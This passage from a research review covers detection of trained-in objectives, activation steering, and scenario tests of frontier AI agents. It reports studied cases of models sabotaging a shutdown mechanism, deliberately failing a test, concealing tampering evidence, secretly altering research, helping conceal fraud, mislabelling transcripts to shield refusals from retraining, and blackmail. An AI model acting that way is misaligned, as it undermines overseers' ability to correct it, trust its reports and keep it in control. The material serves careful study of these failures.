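| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the network could reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations $h^{\text{ft}}$ that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the original activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

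$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^{2}}.$$

In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, so the trace had been useful there. On ordinary text, it improved two models' predictions, as the explanation implies. The third model's predictions got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

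A detection method can therefore succeed on these models by picking up a subject that is active on any text. Training a chatbot on varied conversations left little or no such trace, so the same method could fail on a model whose objective arose in ordinary training. This is a version of Hubinger's worry about planted proxies.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training examples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the GPT-5 agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. But mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended objective, and warn that other artefacts may remain.

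They did not test the reward-model exploiter, whose training began with documents on a single theme. In the open copy, its best-known feature is active at particular words where the model exploits an error, rather than constantly, as a subject might be. Even so, anyone using that model to compare detection methods should first check whether the simple subtraction already reveals its trained-in objective.

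### From the cheese vector to language models

Researchers in this field have subtracted one set of activations from another before. In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and both effects appeared. This surprised them because the network had not been trained to handle such additions. Alex Turner, who suggested the cheese vector, called this control "limited but substantial".

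Several of the same researchers then applied the idea to text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, replaced the two mazes with two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations that these prompts produce at some layer, the edit to the activations $h$ of a new prompt is

$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-),$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The cheese edit has the same form, with the cheese present in $h_+$, absent in $h_-$, and $c = -1$. In both cases a single pair of inputs is enough and the weights stay as they are. Vector steering of language models was not itself new, but earlier methods had searched for each vector by optimization.

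Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL made more than 90 percent of its continuations mention weddings, up from about 2 percent. Effects on more practical measures were smaller. The toxicity score of the language model OPT fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and its text became less fluent. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues later averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

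Later tests found the method unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests steering on 36 multiple-choice datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and concludes that it works only if the model represents the behaviour as a clear linear direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that steering shifts the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on some inputs, and that vectors often fail when a prompt is slightly reworded. *Steering off Course* (2025) calls three related techniques "extremely brittle" across models and tasks.

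There were some signs of this in the maze work, where the cheese vector worked in only one direction and usually failed in mazes with the cheese in a different place. The method transferred from the small network to the large ones, but it still tended to work only in some conditions.

The mechanism did not transfer from the maze to language models. The cheese vector removes cheese from a particular place in the maze, whereas a wedding vector has no location to act on and changes the topic of the text. It is less clear whether language models have goals that researchers can edit in this way. A model that mentions weddings more often has changed its topic, but its goals may be the same. The nearest equivalent of redirecting the mouse would be to subtract the activations for "go to the blue exit" from those for "go to the red exit", add the difference to the model's activations on boards it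 has not seen, and check whether it takes a sensible route to the red exit.

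## Scenario tests of frontier language-model agents

In a scenario test, researchers give a finished language model tools, instructions and a situation, such as working as an office assistant with access to a company's files. They don't change the model's weights. They then investigate why it acted as it did. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, imagine a developer that catches a model putting a security hole in the code that monitors it. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the model misunderstood the original ones, but probably not if it was trying to escape oversight.

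In the small environments, researchers wrote the reward function and generated the training levels, so they knew which goals were consistent with the training rewards. People outside the developer don't know in detail what a frontier model was trained on or what behavior was rewarded. There are also too many candidate goals to list. The model could be following an instruction, playing a role, finishing a task out of habit or pursuing a goal of its own. It may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a CoinRun agent can't recognize a test. Unless researchers have trained a specific objective into the model, they have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

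### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some frontier models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Each model was solving a series of maths problems when it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. The models were also instructed to finish the problems, which they could not do if they allowed the shutdown, so the sabotage could reflect either self-preservation or an attempt to complete the task.

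*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 reanalysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that traced much of the behaviour to this conflict. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied at once in 84 percent of 1,000 runs. When it was also told that this took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. It still complied every time when the message also said that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came only after it had finished the problems. The clearer instructions had the same effect on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

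Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. However, its researchers agreed that a drive to finish the task explained much of the behaviour, and said they had never claimed that the models had a general will to survive.

People still disagree about how reassuring this is. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning much as theorists of "instrumental convergence" predict, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. A clear instruction may override that reasoning without removing it. But if one sentence is enough to make the model accept shutdown, then the goal came from the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can limit it. The results fit both views, but they are evidence against a survival drive strong enough to outweigh a clear instruction in this environment.

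### Five design principles

Kroiz and colleagues drew five principles from building and revising more than 20 environments.

| Principle | Scenario that breaks it | Scenario that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has several plausible causes, or no obvious one | A maths tutor with instructions not to reveal answers refuses to reveal one | The shutdown test, before anyone had explained it |
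| Well-known habits of trained models don't predict the behaviour | While improving a funding email, an assistant learns of serious abuses and tells the investors | In a guessing game, an assistant reads the file that contains the answer |
| The user's intent is clear | The shutdown test, where two instructions conflict | A model has to report anything suspicious about a test, but conceals evidence of tampering |
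| Nothing nudges the model towards the behaviour | While summarizing files, an assistant finds a note that asks it to leave one out and gives a reason | The funding email, where nothing suggests what to do about the abuses |
| The situation is realistic | The guessing game, where the exposed answer could be part of the puzzle | The funding email |

Each principle comes with a quick check. For example, if the behaviour disappears when the researcher clarifies which instruction has priority, unclear instructions probably caused it.

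The shutdown test, the guessing game and the funding email each follow at least one principle and break another. The tampering scenario arguably breaks one too, because the model learns of the tampering from a note in which an earlier copy of itself explains why it kept quiet. Kroiz and colleagues acknowledge that, in their experience, current models rarely misbehave consistently unless the environment is somewhat contrived, though they see cheating on realistic coding tasks as a promising exception. The same conflict between natural and testable environments arose in Hubinger's 2019 proposal.

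### Failing a test on purpose

Kroiz and colleagues showed how to clean up a flawed scenario, using one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In it, a model about to take an arithmetic test reads that if it scores above 50 percent, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 can score nearly 100 percent, but it scored 50 percent or less in 59.3 percent of runs.

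R1's written reasoning suggested that this behavior, which looks like self-preservation, had another cause. R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the test would determine whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. The researchers wrote two new versions of the scenario. Both removed that sentence, lengthened the documentation and marked the passage about consequences as not meant for models. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5 percent in one version and 4.2 percent in the other. The same approach reduced o3's rate from 31.6 percent to zero.

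Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explains the low scores. Their results show that neither model had a goal of being deployed that was strong enough to keep it failing after the rewrite. They are weaker evidence that confusion was the only cause, because the rewrites changed several things at once. One version told models to ignore the passage about consequences, so a model that aimed to be deployed but also followed instructions might have stopped failing too.

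A simpler clarification worked less well. In a companion study, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) kept the original scenario but added that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still scored 50 percent or less in 34.9 percent of 143 runs. It often acknowledged the new sentence, then argued that it should fail anyway so that it would be deployed.

### Changing one factor at a time

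The companion study's main method is to change the scenario so that two explanations predict different behaviour. In the funding email scenario, the model Kimi K2.5 disclosed the abuses to investors in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the abuses with harmless content, it never did anything comparable. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced disclosure to 35 percent, while changes aimed at legal or financial concerns each reduced it by about 10 percentage points. Disclosure fell to about 3 percent only when they removed several of these reasons to disclose together.

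Singh and colleagues also kept the abuses the same and changed the email's recipient. Kimi disclosed the abuses in 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. If the model were only objecting to the abuses, these rates should have been more alike. They infer that it was protecting people with money at stake. However, relevance to the recipient could produce a similar ranking, because an investor has more use for the information than a landlord does.

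Changing a single factor can also miss a real cause if stronger ones hide its effect. In the original scenario, moving the company to another country reduced disclosure only from 65 to 59 percent. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change reduced it from 19 to 3 percent.

The model's explanations did not reliably show what influenced its behavior. When it had to justify its edits to the email, it mentioned protecting investors every time, legal compliance 97 percent of the time, and ethical concerns only 84 percent of the time. Yet removing the ethical content changed its behavior the most.

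In the tampering scenario, R1 concealed the evidence in 46.9 percent of runs. When the note came from an employee instead of an earlier copy of R1, the rate fell to 7.4 percent, while other models' rates fell by half at most. R1 expressed doubts about the note about equally often in both versions, so greater trust in its own copy doesn't explain the difference. R1 often cited consistency with the earlier copy in its reasoning. But it concealed the evidence much less often when the researchers deleted the note's closing request for understanding, so the consistency effect depended partly on that request.

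Changing one sentence in a scenario can also change how a model interprets all the others, even if the researcher didn't intend it. Mazes are easier to edit in isolation, since moving the cheese leaves the walls unchanged. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8 percent of runs of the guessing game when the prompt presented it as a serious assessment, and in 56.5 percent when it was presented as a casual game. But the casual version also made the model more likely to look for a hidden trick, which encourages cheating, so the drop probably understates the effect of the serious framing.

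### Twelve factors in eleven environments

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, applied this approach on a much larger scale. The study tested 23 language models in 11 environments, mostly office tasks, and collected 628,653 samples. It measured "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that break norms or go against what the humans intended, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI.

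They varied 12 factors independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that breaks rules for a purpose:

- whether the prompt gives the AI a goal
- whether its goals conflict with the humans'
- whether it faces replacement or restriction
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

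The six non-strategic factors included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently, the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

The statistical model for an unsanctioned action is

$$P(\text{action}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1 + \dots + c_{12})}},$$

where $b$ is a baseline for each model in each environment and $c_i$ is the effect of the current setting of factor $i$. Effects multiply the odds. If a factor multiplies them by 1.5, it raises a rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent and a rate of 50 percent to 60 percent.

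To compare the two groups of factors, let $A$ be the improvement in the model's fit from the strategic factors alone, $B$ the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and $C$ the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A + (C - B)}{C}.$$

This averages what the strategic factors contribute when they enter the statistical model first, $A$, and when they enter last, $C - B$. Their share was slightly over half on average, and between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 language models with enough data.

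That figure depends on which factors the researchers chose and how they sorted them. For example, they count a stated goal as strategic, although a model that pursues a goal because the prompt gives it that goal is also following an instruction.

Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 percent of cases, so the effect isn't limited to one model or environment. Whether the action would work made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the outcome, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that the cues about this were subtle and the models may have missed them.

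The strategic share showed no clear trend with capability, but more capable models tended to respond more to goal conflict. The newest models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. Some of the response to conflict may be harmless. In one environment, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an email as instructed, which counted as unsanctioned.

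Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare in the first versions of these environments that the researchers had to adjust them until it appeared. Such adjustments can make an irrelevant factor appear to matter. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario in which the model faces a threat, stops when the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become less common even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected a version in which the model happened to misbehave often. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each adjustment on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but the environments remain unlike ordinary use.

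UK AISI's summary for general readers, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, goes further than the paper, arguing that the results support the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour are "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper itself states that it provides no direct evidence on such deeper questions. This caution is justified because a goal conflict might increase rule-breaking just by drawing attention to the opportunity, a possibility the summary also raises.

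### What would count as evidence

Gupta and colleagues argue that studies of "deception", "scheming" or "self-preservation" in AI often claim more than their methods can show. These studies often lack controls that would separate a real internal goal from simpler explanations such as role-play or an ambiguous instruction. Gupta and colleagues use the shutdown test as one of their main examples.

One proposal is to match the evidence to the claim. A behavioural claim is about how often a model does something under stated conditions. A functional claim is that the behaviour has some harmful effect, such as misleading people, and it requires evidence of that effect. A causal claim is about why the behaviour occurs, so it requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

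Measurement is another weakness. Most scenario tests use a language model to judge the transcripts. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous if the risks are catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, but that researchers should not present uncertain findings as settled.

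Their standard for causal claims does not always require looking inside the network, because the cause can be a condition in the prompt. Singh and colleagues' experiment, which varied the recipient, can therefore support the claim that the recipient affects disclosure. It can't establish that Kimi has a goal of protecting investors. For that, the supposed goal would at least have to predict the model's behaviour in quite different scenarios.

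### The case for looking for failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for dramatic failures by writing scenarios, using an automated auditor to play the people in them, and reading the transcripts. They found agents secretly altering research they objected to, helping to conceal fraud, mislabelling data and coaching an employee to disclose confidential information. They argue that concrete cases like these make abstract threats measurable, so that developers can fix them before giving agents more authority.

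This is a good argument for running such tests, but it doesn't make the failure rates representative, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each scenario only 20 times per model and had tuned the scenarios against particular models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while 11 other models did so in only one of their 220 combined runs. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, far more often than most of the others. The researchers can't rule out that it sabotaged the experiment partly because the situation looked artificial.

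Their most controlled experiment used a much simpler task. A language model acting as a judge read a transcript in which another model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, then labeled whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied one sentence, which described how developers would use the labels.

In one version, developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the false label in 85.6 percent of 90 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4 percent. In the reversed version, developers would train against transcripts labelled "compliant", and the rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 percent. The first version works like a distinguishing level because labelling accurately and protecting the refusals require different answers, while the second works like a non-distinguishing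 level because both require the same answer.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7 percent in the first version, though in most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it refused. Vague wording had therefore made it easier for the judges to mislabel. But the wording was equally vague in both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. Some Claude models gave false labels in up to 26.7 percent of calls even when they could choose a label that meant declining to answer. Models from other companies mislabelled much less often, but this is not a fair comparison because the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

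### Was the training reward correct?

None of these results establishes goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which requires that the training reward was correct. Friedl and colleagues define it relative to a training environment, its objective and the conditions the training covered. Outside researchers don't know enough about how a frontier model was trained to apply this definition. Competence is much easier to establish, since an agent that quietly alters an experiment and writes a plausible report has kept its skills.

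The reward may also be at fault. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that fine-tuning on feedback may reward "the appearance of correctness" instead of successful work. If an agent learned to fake success from such feedback, it would be doing what its training rewarded, so the failure would be reward misspecification.

The same behaviour in the shutdown test could have at least three causes. If training penalized every unfinished task, including those the user had stopped, the reward was wrong. If training correctly rewarded stopping on request, but only when the task was already finished, it was consistent with two goals, and the model may have learned the wrong one. Only this second case would be goal misgeneralization. In the third, the model learned to follow instructions, but the prompt contained two that conflicted.

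The labelling result is a better candidate. Anthropic presumably rewarded both honesty and refusing to cause harm, which rarely conflict, so training may not have settled which takes priority when they do. Alternatively, the feedback might have favoured protecting refusals over accuracy. Choosing between these explanations would require the training records. A better-designed scenario could not replace them, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

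### Which controls carry over

Researchers can still reproduce several controls from small environments. They can change one factor while keeping the rest of the text fixed, vary many factors at random, and include a version that gives the agent nothing to react to. They can also check competence. When Singh and colleagues reversed the sandbagging scenario, so that low scores had the bad consequences, R1 scored 50 percent or less in only 5 of 432 runs. In simple tasks such as labelling, researchers can know the correct answer in advance.

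Running the same model many times is easy, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved if trained with another seed. Comparing models from several companies doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because those models also differ in data, size and training method. Outside researchers also can't vary the share of a frontier model's training cases that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, inspect its reward function or calculate the best action in an open-ended office task.

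DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 have public weights, so outsiders could combine scenario tests with probes and activation interventions, although Singh and colleagues used only the models' inputs and outputs. With closed models, usually only the developer has the access to internals that these methods require.

Experiments with small agents don't show researchers how to control for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures, because only the second can adjust its behavior to pass. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in the funding email scenario whether or not it mentioned a test. This suggests that its suspicion made little difference, but the comparison can detect only suspicions that the model wrote down. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suppressed Claude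 Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. The model's blackmail rate in an earlier scenario then rose from zero to about 7 percent.
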